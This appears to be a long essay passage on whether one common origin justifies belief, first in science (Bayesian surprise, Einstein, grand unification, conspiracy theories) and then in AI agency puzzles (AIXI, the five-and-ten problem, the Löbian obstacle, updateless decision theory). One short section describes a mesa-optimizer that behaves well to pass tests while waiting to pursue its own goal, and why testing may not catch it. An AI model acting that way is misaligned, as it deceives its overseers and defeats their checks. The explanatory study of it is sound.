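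Lupus is a hundred times more probable, because it requires one unlikely thing to be true instead of two. Blanchard calls this advantage "explanatory coherence". The explanation of the rash makes the explanation of the pleuritis more probable because they are the same.

This shows how a unifying theory can be more credible even when it does not make the facts informative about each other. But Myrvold points out that the advantage depends on how common the diseases are. If lupus affected only one person in 100,000, ten times as many people would have both of the other diseases. A doctor should then prefer the diagnosis with two causes, even though a general preference for common origins would favor lupus.

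Lange's other main example is Einstein's proposal, also from 1905, that light comes in separate packets, or quanta. This connected several effects that had seemed unrelated. A rival hypothesis, that light does not come in quanta but by coincidence always behaves as if it did, connects the same effects just as tightly. Lange thinks the evidence supports the first hypothesis more, because only quanta would explain the effects.

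Myrvold and Blanchard agree that quanta were far more believable than the coincidence, but they say this is because such a coincidence was extremely improbable from the start. They are right about the evidence, because if two hypotheses give every observation the same probability, no observation can change the odds between them.

But this makes the starting probabilities very important, particularly for theories such as Einstein's and Lorentz's that predict the same measurements. Myrvold offers only one maxim for choosing these probabilities, "Place little prior credence in things you take to be improbable", and admits that it is empty. Blanchard's explanatory coherence does not help either. He concedes that a hypothesis that traces many facts to one enormous coincidence scores at least as well on his measure as one that traces them to a law of nature.

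### Surprise as evidence

Castellani and colleagues return to a point that Whewell stressed and Janssen largely ignored. Nobody had expected a single law to explain everything Kepler had found about the planets. For many sets of facts there is no such law to find, so the discovery that one exists is itself informative. Their model uses three statements:

- T: the true theory of these facts is unified. (By "true" they mean only that it would agree with all the data anyone could collect on the subject.)
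- F: scientists have found a unified theory that fits the data they have.
- E: at least one unified theory fits those data, whether or not anyone has found it.

If the true theory is unified, then at least one unified theory fits the data, namely the true one. So P(E | T) = 1. Finding a unified theory also proves that one exists. The authors assume that actually finding it reveals nothing more about T than knowing that it exists would, so P(T | F) = P(T | E). By Bayes' theorem,

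P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E).

Since P(E | T) = 1, the probability of E is P(T) + P(not T) × P(E | not T), and therefore

P(T | F) = P(T) / [P(T) + P(not T) × P(E | not T)].

P(T) is the probability, before a unified theory is found, that the true theory is unified, and P(not T) is the probability that it isn't. P(E | not T) is the probability that some unified theory would fit the data even though the truth is not unified. If this is small, finding a unified theory that fits the data is strong evidence for T.

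The best numerical example comes from particle physics. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow noticed that the known particles fall neatly into the families required by a "grand unified" theory, in which the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces are aspects of a single force. Physicists have since estimated that, under plausible conditions, only about 3.2 per cent of possible sets of particles would do this. Castellani and colleagues suppose that grand unification had a probability of 0.03 before anyone checked. The neat fit raises it to

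0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.032) = 0.49.

If physicists could have made any set of particles fit, P(E | not T) would have been 1 and the probability would have stayed at 0.03.

The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who began at 0.001 would end at only 0.03. The 0.49 figure leaves out all the other evidence, so it is not a current estimate for grand unification. Experiments later ruled out Georgi and Glashow's simplest theory, which predicted that protons would decay more often than they do.

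Even if the true theory is unified, a particular unified theory may not be the true one. Discovering one unified theory can also show people how to build others. After Georgi and Glashow's theory, physicists found more grand unified theories that fit the same particles, so the 0.49 has to be divided among them. In an invented example with only one known unified theory, Castellani and colleagues start with P(T) at 0.18 and P(E | not T) at 0.1. The formula gives 0.69, and allowing for a small chance of a second unified theory reduces this to 0.66. Without the surprise, the theory's probability would have been 0.18.

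### Why a conspiracy theory gains nothing

Conspiracy theories unify many facts. A believer might attribute a plane crash, a bank failure and a minister's resignation to one group of plotters. Believers often treat how much the theory unifies as the best reason to accept it, and Castellani and colleagues think Janssen's account implies that they are right whenever the theory is well made.

Their own account does not, because conspiracy theories are very easy to make. A witness who contradicts the theory may be one of the plotters, and missing documents may be part of a cover-up. Someone with enough patience could connect almost any set of events like this, so P(E | not T) is close to 1. If we set it at 0.98 and start from the same 0.03 as before, the formula gives

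0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.98) = 0.031.

How strongly a good fit supports a conspiracy theory depends on how many sets of events the theory could be made to fit. A believer who has not thought about this may be sincerely surprised that everything fits, even though a fit was never unlikely.

The same test is useful for theories about paradoxes, even though nobody can put numbers on them. Any contradiction can be made to fit Priest's inclosure schema, so the fact that Russell's paradox and the liar both fit it is very little evidence that they have a common cause. Whitehead and Russell's theory of types blocked seven paradoxes at once, but it also excluded parts of ordinary mathematics, and a ban that broad was likely to block many paradoxes whether or not they had the same cause.

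### Facts about the subject

Norton rejects all these calculations, calling Bayesian analysis "a smokescreen of superfluous mathematical formulae". He holds that common origin inferences succeed when the facts of the particular subject support them, and that no general rule makes them reliable.

He starts by observing that the conclusion of any such inference goes beyond the evidence. Any rule for making these inferences must therefore fail in some circumstances. We can add an exception for those circumstances, but the new rule will fail in others. For example, if a city goes dark, it would be a mistake to infer a power failure if we knew that the residents had planned to switch off their lights at that moment as a protest. What we should infer depends on what we know about the city.

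Newton gave a rule in the *Principia* that we should assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible. His examples included the fall of stones in Europe and America, and the light of a kitchen fire and the Sun. Stones do fall for the same reason in both places, but a fire shines because something is burning, and the Sun shines because of nuclear fusion. The two inferences have the same form, so their form cannot explain why only one succeeded. The inference about light failed because, as with phlogiston, there was no such common cause.

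Norton's account explains well why inferences of the same form can differ in quality, but it is less helpful for judging an inference in advance. For Norton, an inference can be sound even if the person making it doesn't know the fact that makes it sound. Newton knew no detailed physics of falling stones or of burning, so he could not have used this account to tell his good inference from his bad one. Norton advises people in this position to learn more about the subject instead of looking for a better rule of inference.

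His treatment of Einstein and Lorentz has a similar weakness. He says the fact that supports Einstein's inference is that measured lengths and times reflect the real ones. Lorentz denied exactly this, so the argument would not have persuaded him. Norton argues more convincingly that Lorentz's theory required one state of motion to be true rest in the ether, but implied that no experiment could find out which. A theory may adopt an assumption provisionally in the hope that evidence for it will turn up, but by Lorentz's own account no evidence for this one could.

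Norton disagrees with the people he criticises less than his remark about smokescreens suggests. The figure of 3.2 per cent for grand unification is a fact about particle physics of the kind he wants people to look for. Physicists worked it out by studying what sets of particles are possible. His complaint is stronger where nobody can do such a study, because a made-up value for P(E | not T) adds nothing to the reasons for choosing it.

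### A reason to keep working

Norton also argues that Copernicus's system looks more convincing now than it should have looked at first, because we know what people discovered later. In 1651, more than a century after Copernicus published, the astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli counted 49 arguments for the Earth's motion and 77 against it. In 1674 the English scientist Robert Hooke still called the Earth's motion a hypothesis. By unifying the planets' motions, Copernicus gave people a good reason to look for more evidence. Galileo found some with his telescope, including the phases of Venus, and Newton supplied the physics that made a moving Earth believable.

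Duerr and Wolf propose more generally that when one idea would explain many things, scientists are justified in pursuing it, which means developing and testing it, but should not believe it for that reason alone. One of their arguments weighs the expected benefits of pursuing an idea against the effort required. Suppose one project has a one-in-ten chance of explaining eight anomalies, and another that takes as long has an even chance of explaining one. On average the first explains 0.8 anomalies and the second 0.5, so a scientist could reasonably choose the first while expecting it to fail. The effort required also matters, and they think an idea takes less effort to pursue if it is simple, easy to test and close to methods that scientists already know.

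They also drop Janssen's preference for common origins that are causes. Janssen himself later said that special relativity explains the shrinking of moving bodies but does not cause it. Dropping the preference makes the proposal easier to apply to paradoxes, whose common root would be a mistaken assumption or a missing concept rather than an event or a hidden object.

Scientists who pursue a provisional hypothesis must also be willing to give it up. In 1948 Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed that the universe looks much the same at all times as well as in all places. They inferred that new matter must constantly appear to keep the density of the expanding universe the same. Cosmologists spent several decades looking for independent support for the underlying principle, did not find it, and gave the theory up. Norton treats this as a normal way for a provisional hypothesis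 to end. The cosmologists did better than Le Verrier, who believed in the planet Vulcan until he died.

### Where the disagreement lies

The pursuit proposal conflicts with Janssen's 2002 view that common origins justify belief as well as further work. It is compatible with Myrvold's account, because he too thinks explanatory power can make a hypothesis worth developing without making it more credible, and because Duerr and Wolf leave open whether unification is also evidence. Nobody in this debate takes coincidence seriously as an explanation of light or of the planets.

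They do disagree about whether a common origin counts as evidence in its own right. Lange thinks it does, as Janssen did in 2002. Myrvold disagrees, as do Castellani and colleagues, who think the support comes from the surprise and that explanatory power as such adds nothing. Blanchard wanted to defend explanation but ended up closer to Myrvold, because the only advantage he could find for common origins was a higher starting probability, which some coincidences also have. The case against Lange seems convincing. A common origin makes a theory more credible when it replaces several improbable assumptions with one or makes some facts predictable from others, and the probability calculations already include both effects.

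Castellani and colleagues also disagree with Myrvold about what can count as evidence. To separate the two views, they imagine that Einstein had published special relativity before any experiment bore on it. The theory would have united Newton's mechanics with the theory of electricity and magnetism, but no measurement in one field would have helped to predict a measurement in the other, so Myrvold's unification term would be zero. Castellani and colleagues think the theory would still have deserved a good deal of belief, because the two older theories rested on such different principles that nobody had reason to expect a single theory to cover both.

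Part of this dispute is about definitions. If "the theory" means special relativity, it is unified by definition, so nobody can learn that it is. But if it means whatever theory Einstein was going to come up with, we can learn that it is unified. Castellani and colleagues admit that someone could reach the same final probability without any surprise by starting with a much stronger belief in unification. But that person would have to expect unified theories even in subjects where nobody has found one. On the surprise model, someone can consistently doubt that any unified theory will fit the facts, then take one seriously when it is found to fit, before it has passed any new tests.

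## Which puzzles about agency are said to share one root?

Nobody has yet found a unified theory of agency, so people who hope that its puzzles have one root rely on a shared theme, embeddedness. In the standard model, a rational agent stands outside the world it acts on, and the puzzles appear when researchers put the agent inside that world.

### An agent outside its world

*Embedded Agency* introduces the standard model through Alexei, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and learns about it only from the screen. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

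AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical version of Alexei. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its environment is unknown, so its calculations cover every environment that a computer program could produce. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight.

Let h be the history so far, and let W(h) be the total weight of the programs that fit it, meaning those that would have answered AIXI's actions with exactly the observations and rewards it received. Write (h, a, o, r) for the same history with one more step added, in which AIXI takes action a and receives observation o and reward r. If AIXI takes action a now, it in effect gives that result the probability W(h, a, o, r) / W(h). The most reward it can expect from now on is then

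V(h) = max_a Σ_{o, r} [W(h, a, o, r) / W(h)] × [r + V(h, a, o, r)],

where V is zero after the last step. For each action, the formula averages over everything that might happen next, adding the immediate reward to the most that AIXI can expect afterwards. AIXI takes the action with the highest average.

For example, suppose one step remains and only two programs fit everything that has happened so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI in effect assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the shorter program gives a reward of 1 for going left and the longer one gives a reward of 3 for going right, the expected rewards are 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so AIXI goes left.

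No program could fully carry out AIXI's calculation, and AIXI considers only environments that programs can produce, so none of those environments contains anything as powerful as AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter. AIXI reacts to what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

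### An agent inside its world

Alexei's counterpart, Emmy, is part of the environment she wants to change. Unlike him, she has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can think about herself and improve herself, and is made of parts like those of everything else.

These differences led Demski and Garrabrant to divide the subject into four areas. *Decision theory* is about how an agent can choose between actions when its choice is just another fact about the world. *Embedded world-models* concerns how to fit a useful model of the world into a small part of it. *Robust delegation* is about creating successors that an agent can trust, including its own future self. *Subsystem alignment* is about preventing an agent's parts from working against the whole.

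### Five dollars or ten

Suppose Emmy can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. She should take the ten. But if she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will, she gives taking the five a probability of zero. The usual way to calculate what would happen if she took the five is then

P(result | five) = P(result and five) / P(five) = 0/0,

which has no value.

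An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can end up taking the five. Consider a program A and a universe U that pays A the value of whichever bill it takes. A knows the code of both. It searches for proofs of statements of the form

"If A takes 5, U pays x, and if A takes 10, U pays y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If A finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. If it searches for a long time without finding one, it takes the 10. This looks safe, but if the search is long enough, A always takes the 5.

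The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P mean "P is provable". By *Löb's theorem*, if a reasonably strong system of arithmetic can prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P"), it can prove P. An article in Inference explains why this is surprising. If the system's axioms are sound, whatever it proves is true, so □P → P is true for every P. Yet the system can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P.

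Löb's proof resembles Curry's paradox, with "provable" in place of "true". Let C be the sentence "If C is provable, then P", and suppose the system can prove □P → P.

1. If C is provable, the system can also prove that C is provable. These two facts together give it a proof of P. So if C is provable, P is provable.
2. By assumption, if P is provable, then P. So if C is provable, then P.
3. This is what C says, so the system has now proved C.
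4. C is therefore provable, and P follows from step 2.

To apply the theorem to A, let P be the statement "If A takes 5, U pays 5, and if A takes 10, U pays 0."

1. Suppose P is provable. Then A finds a suitable proof and takes the 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. U pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A does not take the 10. In standard logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its "if" part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
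4. So if P is provable, P is true. Since A knows its own code and the universe's, its proof system can prove this too.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. A finds the proof and takes the 5.

The claim that A would get nothing for taking the 10 is true in formal logic, but only because A doesn't take it, and it is false as advice. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of this claim spurious, and thinking for longer does not help A avoid it.

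In *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a commenter objects to a version of the agent that acts only if it proves one particular statement, because it follows an arbitrary instruction instead of trying to get the most money. *Embedded Agency* acknowledges a similar weakness in A, which takes the 10 only by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what both bills pay, starting with the shortest, and take the better bill according to the first proof it found. In this simple universe it would take the 10, because it is very easy to prove that each bill pays its own value. But someone could replace U with a much more complicated program that always pays the same amounts. The agent would then find a spurious proof first, because only a genuine proof would have to work through the complications.

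Making the agent less certain about its own behaviour often doesn't help. Imagine a robot that nearly always takes the left path but knows that a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right. It concludes that if it went right it would be malfunctioning, which would have many other bad consequences. If this is the only reason it goes left, it is making a mistake, because the reason has nothing to do with where the right-hand path leads.

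Alexei has no such trouble because his choices are not part of the game's code. The assumption of separation from the world fails for Emmy. People who write about the problem tend to restore this separation without noticing, by describing a universe with a gap in it and then trying out different agents in the gap. One proposed repair keeps the agent's code out of the axioms it reasons from. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* observed that this seems to work by bringing back a Cartesian barrier between the decision and everything else.

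### A world too big to model

An agent that updates by Bayes' theorem multiplies the probability it already gave each hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. The agent can become confident of the truth only if it gave the truth some probability at the start, a condition called *realizability*. AIXI satisfies this condition in any environment that a program could produce.

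Emmy cannot hold an exact model of her world, because it would have to include her own memory and the model stored in it. The part describing Emmy would alone be as big as she is. Her memory also has fewer possible states than her world. A 10-bit memory, for example, has 1,024 states, while a 20-bit world has more than a million, so each memory state would have to stand for many different worlds.

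Even a huge world might have a description short enough for Emmy to store, if its laws and starting state were simple. But working out what that description predicts could take far more computing than she can do, and until she knows what it predicts, she can't use Bayes' theorem to decide how strongly to believe it. Uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply is called *logical uncertainty*, and standard probability theory doesn't allow for it.

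Some guarantees hold without realizability. If an agent gives a hypothesis a starting probability of 1/8, its total loss will never exceed that hypothesis's by more than log₂ 8 = 3 bits, where the loss on each prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. But the agent's beliefs need not settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads two thirds of the time and that it lands heads one third of the time, and starts with even odds between them. Each head doubles the odds on the first hypothesis, and each tail halves them. If heads are ahead by ten, the agent favours the first hypothesis by 1,024 to 1, and if tails are ahead by ten, it favours the second just as strongly. A fair coin will produce both leads again and again, so the agent will keep switching from near-certainty in one false hypothesis to near-certainty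 in the other.

Emmy fails the assumption of *sufficient size*, but meeting it would not guarantee realizability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if AIXI's environment contains another AIXI, the true environment is not among those it considers. This is because each agent has to predict something as powerful as itself, not because AIXI is too small. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone mapping the route of an unfinished road, when the builders will look at the map and build the road somewhere else, so no map can be right even with unlimited paper.

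Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way of putting AIXI into its world, which is to have it predict its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter's results make that less certain. They proved that such an agent can fail to learn a simple environment in which each reward equals the last action, 0 or 1. But their proof allows an adversary to choose the actions, and they don't know whether the agent would choose such misleading ones. They also proved that after a standard adjustment to its probabilities, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment that a program could produce.

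### Trusting a successor

Alexei can treat himself as something that never changes, whereas Emmy can learn, rewrite her own code or build a more capable agent. She wants her successor to pursue her goals, but it is useful to her because it can work out things she can't, so she can't check in advance everything it will do. People trust their future selves in a similar way. Someone driving to a new city plans the route beforehand, but not every step they will take after arriving.

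Suppose Emmy and her successor both use the same proof system, T, and the successor presses a button only if T proves that the button is safe. Emmy would like to prove in T that the successor will press only safe buttons. The obvious way is to prove, for every button b, that

if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

This has the form □P → P, so, by Löb's theorem, T can prove it only for buttons that T can also prove safe. If Emmy could prove it for every button, T would prove that every button is safe, including any that set off a bomb.

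Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff described this *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. If Emmy used a stronger system than T, she could prove that T's conclusions about buttons are true, and so trust a successor that used T. But *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains that an agent can then trust only agents whose reasoning is strictly weaker than its own. Most people want the opposite from a successor. It also makes it hard for an agent to trust its own future self, which would normally reason with the same system.

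Emmy could trust her successors without proof, but that can go wrong too. Suppose she wants to finish a job eventually and trusts her future self to do it. She can then conclude that it is safe to leave the job until tomorrow. She can reason the same way tomorrow, so the job may never get done. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

The assumption of a *fixed self* fails here. In the standard model, the same agent makes the plan and carries it out, with unchanged abilities and goals, so it never has to ask whether to trust itself.

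### A search that finds another searcher

Searching for a program that does a job well is often easier than writing one. Engineers build translation systems this way, by trying many possible programs and keeping what works. If the space of possible programs is rich enough, the one selected may itself search for ways to reach a goal. Researchers call the original search the *base optimizer* and a program it finds that also searches a *mesa-optimizer*.

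A selection process and the thing it selects can have different goals. Suppose a company tests thousands of programs for a delivery robot and keeps the one that collects parcels fastest. If all the test parcels are in brown boxes, a program that aims to collect brown boxes will do as well as one that aims to collect parcels, and its goal may be easier to pursue. The difference appears only when the robot starts work and takes brown boxes from somebody's shelves. Evolution is a real example. It favoured organisms that left many descendants, but humans want many other things, and some choose to have no children.

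A mesa-optimizer that understood the tests could also behave well to pass them while waiting for a chance to pursue its own goal. *Embedded Agency* explains why longer tests might not catch it. Suppose a good program prints 1 forever, while a bad one eventually prints 0, perhaps after a long time. Let BB(L) be the longest wait before the first 0 among all bad programs of L bits. Someone who can't understand the code would have to watch an L-bit program print BB(L) ones to be sure it was good.

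But BB(L) grows faster than any function that a program can compute. If a program could calculate an upper limit on the wait, it could identify all the good programs by running each one for that long, which would solve Turing's halting problem. Even if every bad program of L bits except the slowest failed immediately, the average wait would still grow faster than any computable function.

In this case, the assumption of *indivisibility* fails. The standard model treats an agent as one thing with one goal, so it cannot describe a conflict between the agent's parts.

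### What the links between the puzzles show

Demski and Garrabrant treat their four areas as parts of one concept, "not four separate problems", and describe several links between them. Emmy can improve herself only because she is made of parts. If her world is much larger than she is, it may contain copies of her, which makes it unclear where her inputs and outputs are. For example, if two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, it is unclear whether each should choose as if it controlled both. World-models and delegation are also linked, because Bayesian updating is the main known way to keep an agent's actions on Monday from working against its actions on Tuesday, and a small agent can't fully carry it out.

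These links are real, but they don't require a common root. Demski and Garrabrant end their survey by listing four things researchers don't know how to do: think about an environment larger than themselves, think about the consequences of actions, think about what they want, and act reliably on what they want. In their account, solving the earlier problems would still leave the later ones unsolved. If so, the puzzles depend on one another without having the same cause.

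The history of the cluster gives mixed evidence that its puzzles share a root. Demski and Garrabrant call it "largely a refactoring" of an earlier research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, and both lists came from asking which aspects of real-world optimization were most confusing. People had collected many of the puzzles before anyone organised them around embeddedness, which counts slightly in favour of the theme. However, calling an agent embedded denies four assumptions, and a puzzle fits the theme if the failure of any one of them causes it. As with Priest's inclosure schema, an easy fit is weak evidence of a common cause.

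### Removing one difficulty at a time

A better test is to imagine removing one difficulty and see which puzzles disappear. The first difficulty to remove is limited computing power. If Emmy could compute without limit but still lived inside her world, the five-and-ten problem would remain, because A takes the 5 only if it has enough time to find the spurious proof. The Löbian obstacle would also remain, because it depends on what a system can prove and not on how fast. Realizability would become easier to achieve, unless her world contained other agents as powerful as Emmy.

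Another candidate for the shared root is self-reference. An astronomer who observes stars she cannot affect does not need to reason about her own choices to predict their movements. So she avoids the five-and-ten problem and the Löbian obstacle, but she still can't store an exact model of the sky.

Conflicting goals can arise even without embeddedness. A person sitting outside a video game could search for a program to play it for them and get a mesa-optimizer. This requires only that they can't fully understand the program they choose.

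| Puzzle | Assumption that fails | Would unlimited computing remove it? | Would avoiding self-reference remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten problem | Separation | No | Yes |
| Lack of realizability | Sufficient size | Only if there are no equally powerful agents | No |
| Löbian obstacle | Fixed self | No | Yes |
| Search that finds a searcher | Indivisibility | Unclear | No |

(The unclear case depends on how the agent uses its computing power. It might work out the answer itself, or it might run an even larger search.)

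The puzzles in the table seem to have at least three roots: self-reference, limited computing and conflicting goals. Work on AIXI supports separating the first two. Researchers at MIRI devised a version of AIXI that can give some probability to environments containing agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it, but say its main limitation is that it still needs unlimited computing. The researchers could therefore handle self-reference without limiting the agent to a realistic amount of computing.

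Embeddedness explains why a real agent faces all four puzzles, which the standard model avoids by mistakenly putting the agent outside the world. It does not follow that one new concept would resolve them all. A person who leaves a house similarly loses protection from rain, cold and burglars all at once, but those three dangers do not have a common cause.

### The two puzzles that share a theorem

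The case for a common root is strongest for the five-and-ten problem and the Löbian obstacle, because both arise from Löb's theorem. Patrick LaVictoire, whose introduction to the theorem is the subject of MIRI's *New report* (2015), explains that the theorem often appears in MIRI's papers because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. Lawvere's theorem describes the same kind of self-reference.

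*A simple model of the Löbstacle* draws another connection between the two puzzles. Its agents can quit, continue or explode, and they consider these actions in a certain order. If an agent has to consider exploding before it reaches a correct conclusion about continuing, its earlier self can't trust it. The order in which an agent considers proofs also matters in the fairer version of the five-and-ten problem.

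But only one of these two puzzles still arises when agents reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so such agents do not face the Löbian obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) built on this observation in *Understanding Trust*, sketching proofs that, under strong assumptions, certain agents that maximise expected utility never prefer to modify themselves. The five-and-ten problem, by contrast, has probabilistic versions, such as the division by zero and the robot that fears a cosmic ray.

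Avoiding Löb's theorem also did not fully solve the problem of trust. In the most realistic of these proofs, an agent doesn't have to know what it will choose later, but it must estimate the value of that choice as well as if it knew. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They link this weakness to embedded agency and bounded rationality, and say that a realistic result would need to cover agents that are uncertain about the results of their own computations. The same uncertainty prevents Emmy from using a short description of her world, so the puzzle about trust, which began with self-reference, now also involves limited computing.

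## What happened when single ideas were tried on many agency puzzles at once?

Researchers have already tried several single ideas on many of the agency puzzles, so the hope for one insight rests on more than comparisons with other sciences. The most fully tested idea is updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent using UDT follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations.

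### Choosing a policy

Most philosophers who work on decisions defend one of two theories, and Newcomb's problem shows how they differ. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices very reliably, offers you two boxes. The open box contains $1,000. Omega put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. Under *causal decision theory* you should take both, because your choice can't change what is already in the box. Under *evidential decision theory* you should take only the closed box, because nearly everyone who does so finds $1 million.

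Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* changed what the agent chooses. The agent is a program S that receives an input (everything it remembers and perceives) and must return an output. The world is a larger program that runs S, perhaps in several places. For example, Omega may have run a copy of S yesterday to make its prediction. The agent works out how the whole world would go if S returned each possible output, and returns the output whose results it likes best. It does not first use its input to rule out worlds.

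Dai soon found a fault in this version. Suppose somebody copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and lets each choose A or B. Each copy gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. An agent that considers only the output for its own number has no reason to prefer either letter. In the corrected version the agent chooses a whole policy, which assigns an output to every possible input. Tyrrell McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

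EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E),

where E is a way the world might go, M(f, E) is how probable the agent thinks E is if it adopts f, and U(E) is how much it values E. The agent finds the best policy before looking at its input, and only then applies it. "A for 1, B for 2" is worth $10 to each copy, and so is the reverse. Both copies do the same calculation, so they will pick the same one of these policies if they have a fixed rule for breaking ties.

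### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov described a harder case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, which never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails. It asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

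0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply costs $100. An agent that updates on the result will refuse, although the day before it would gladly have signed a contract forcing it to pay. An agent that follows UDT pays without a contract.

Omega does not have to be very reliable. If it predicts correctly with probability q, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 0.505.

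The answer depends more on what else might have happened. One commenter imagined a rival being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anybody who would have refused Omega. If you had a probability p of meeting No-mega and otherwise met Omega, paying would be worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing $10,000p, so you should pay only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent keeps using this p even when it is talking to Omega and knows that No-mega isn't there. Another commenter found that obviously wrong and asked why anyone should use old probabilities when they have better ones.

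UDT removes the conflict between the plan and the act, but someone who refuses to pay denies that a policy's value before the toss is a reason to follow it afterwards, which is not a mistake in arithmetic. Counterfactual mugging is therefore *recast* as the question of whether a rational agent should evaluate acts or policies.

### The driver who cannot remember

In the absent-minded driver problem, which doesn't involve Omega, a driver is on a road with two exits that look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. He gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both.

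Suppose first that he can't choose at random. Always continuing is worth 1 and always exiting is worth 0, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be either one. Leaving now seems worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he wants to change his plan, although nothing unexpected has happened. If he always reasons like this, he will leave at the first exit and get nothing.

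Now let him continue with probability p at each exit. The value of this policy is

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. But the conflict comes back. With this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so at any exit the probability that it is the first is 0.6. If he thinks he can now choose a new p for this exit and any later one, he will expect

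0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. The only plan he would not want to abandon is p = 4/9, and that is worth just 1.19.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reviewed the many replies to their puzzle and wrote that they were still confused about how to resolve it. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argued that there is no paradox, because a driver at one exit controls only his choice at that exit and should treat his behaviour at the other as fixed. If he continues at the other exit with probability 2/3, leaving and continuing at this one both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to change his plan.

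An updateless driver uses only the first calculation. *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an introductory article, counts this simplicity in UDT's favour. UDT also shows what was wrong with the reasoning that led to 1/3. The driver assumed a 40 per cent chance that he had already passed the first exit, but that figure came from his old policy, and he would have passed that exit less often under the new one.

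The absent-minded driver is the best candidate for a puzzle that UDT *dissolves*, although Aumann and his colleagues reach 2/3 without it. The two approaches differ when the driver can't randomise, which is the case where Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox has its full strength. If he treats his choice at the other exit as fixed, no plan is stable, because he wants to leave here if he expects to continue there, and to continue here if he expects to leave there. An updateless driver continues and gets 1, the most he can get without randomising.

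### One structure, with an exception

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) explains that one idea handles all these cases because in each of them the same policy operates at more than one point. The driver uses it at both exits, and in Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging it affects Omega's prediction as well as the agent's act. An agent that updates on being at one of these points counts only what its policy does there. This shared cause is more specific than embeddedness, and it does produce several puzzles.

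The same essay also discusses the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people likely both to smoke and to get cancer. As in Newcomb's problem, an earlier event is correlated with the choice, but here most people think you should smoke if you enjoy it. The essay reaches the same answer by arguing that the lesion interfered with the agent's program before the agent could control it, so UDT ignores the correlation. One reader, who otherwise praised the essay, thought this seemed like cheating. The distinction between the two problems may be right, but whoever applies UDT has to supply it by first deciding what depends on the agent's policy.

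### The ten problems behind UDT

In 2012 Dai published a *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*. He described UDT as a step towards solving them. The grades below are judgements about how much progress it made.

| Problem on Dai's list | What UDT does to it |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Recasts it: should agents evaluate acts or policies? |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Recasts it in the same way for exact copies |
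| Sleeping Beauty | Recasts it: how should she count her winnings? |
| Uncertainty about who or where one is | Recasts it in the same way |
| How to decide if all possible worlds exist | Recasts it: how much should one care about each world? |
| Quantum immortality | Recasts it in the same way |
| How an agent can care about the world and not just its inputs | Recasts it: how can one translate preferences into preferences about programs? |
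| Whether the world might be beyond any computer | Recasts it: which mathematical structures should one care about? |
| What decisions are and which consequences count | Recasts it: what would follow if a program gave a different output? |
| Logical uncertainty | Leaves it untouched |

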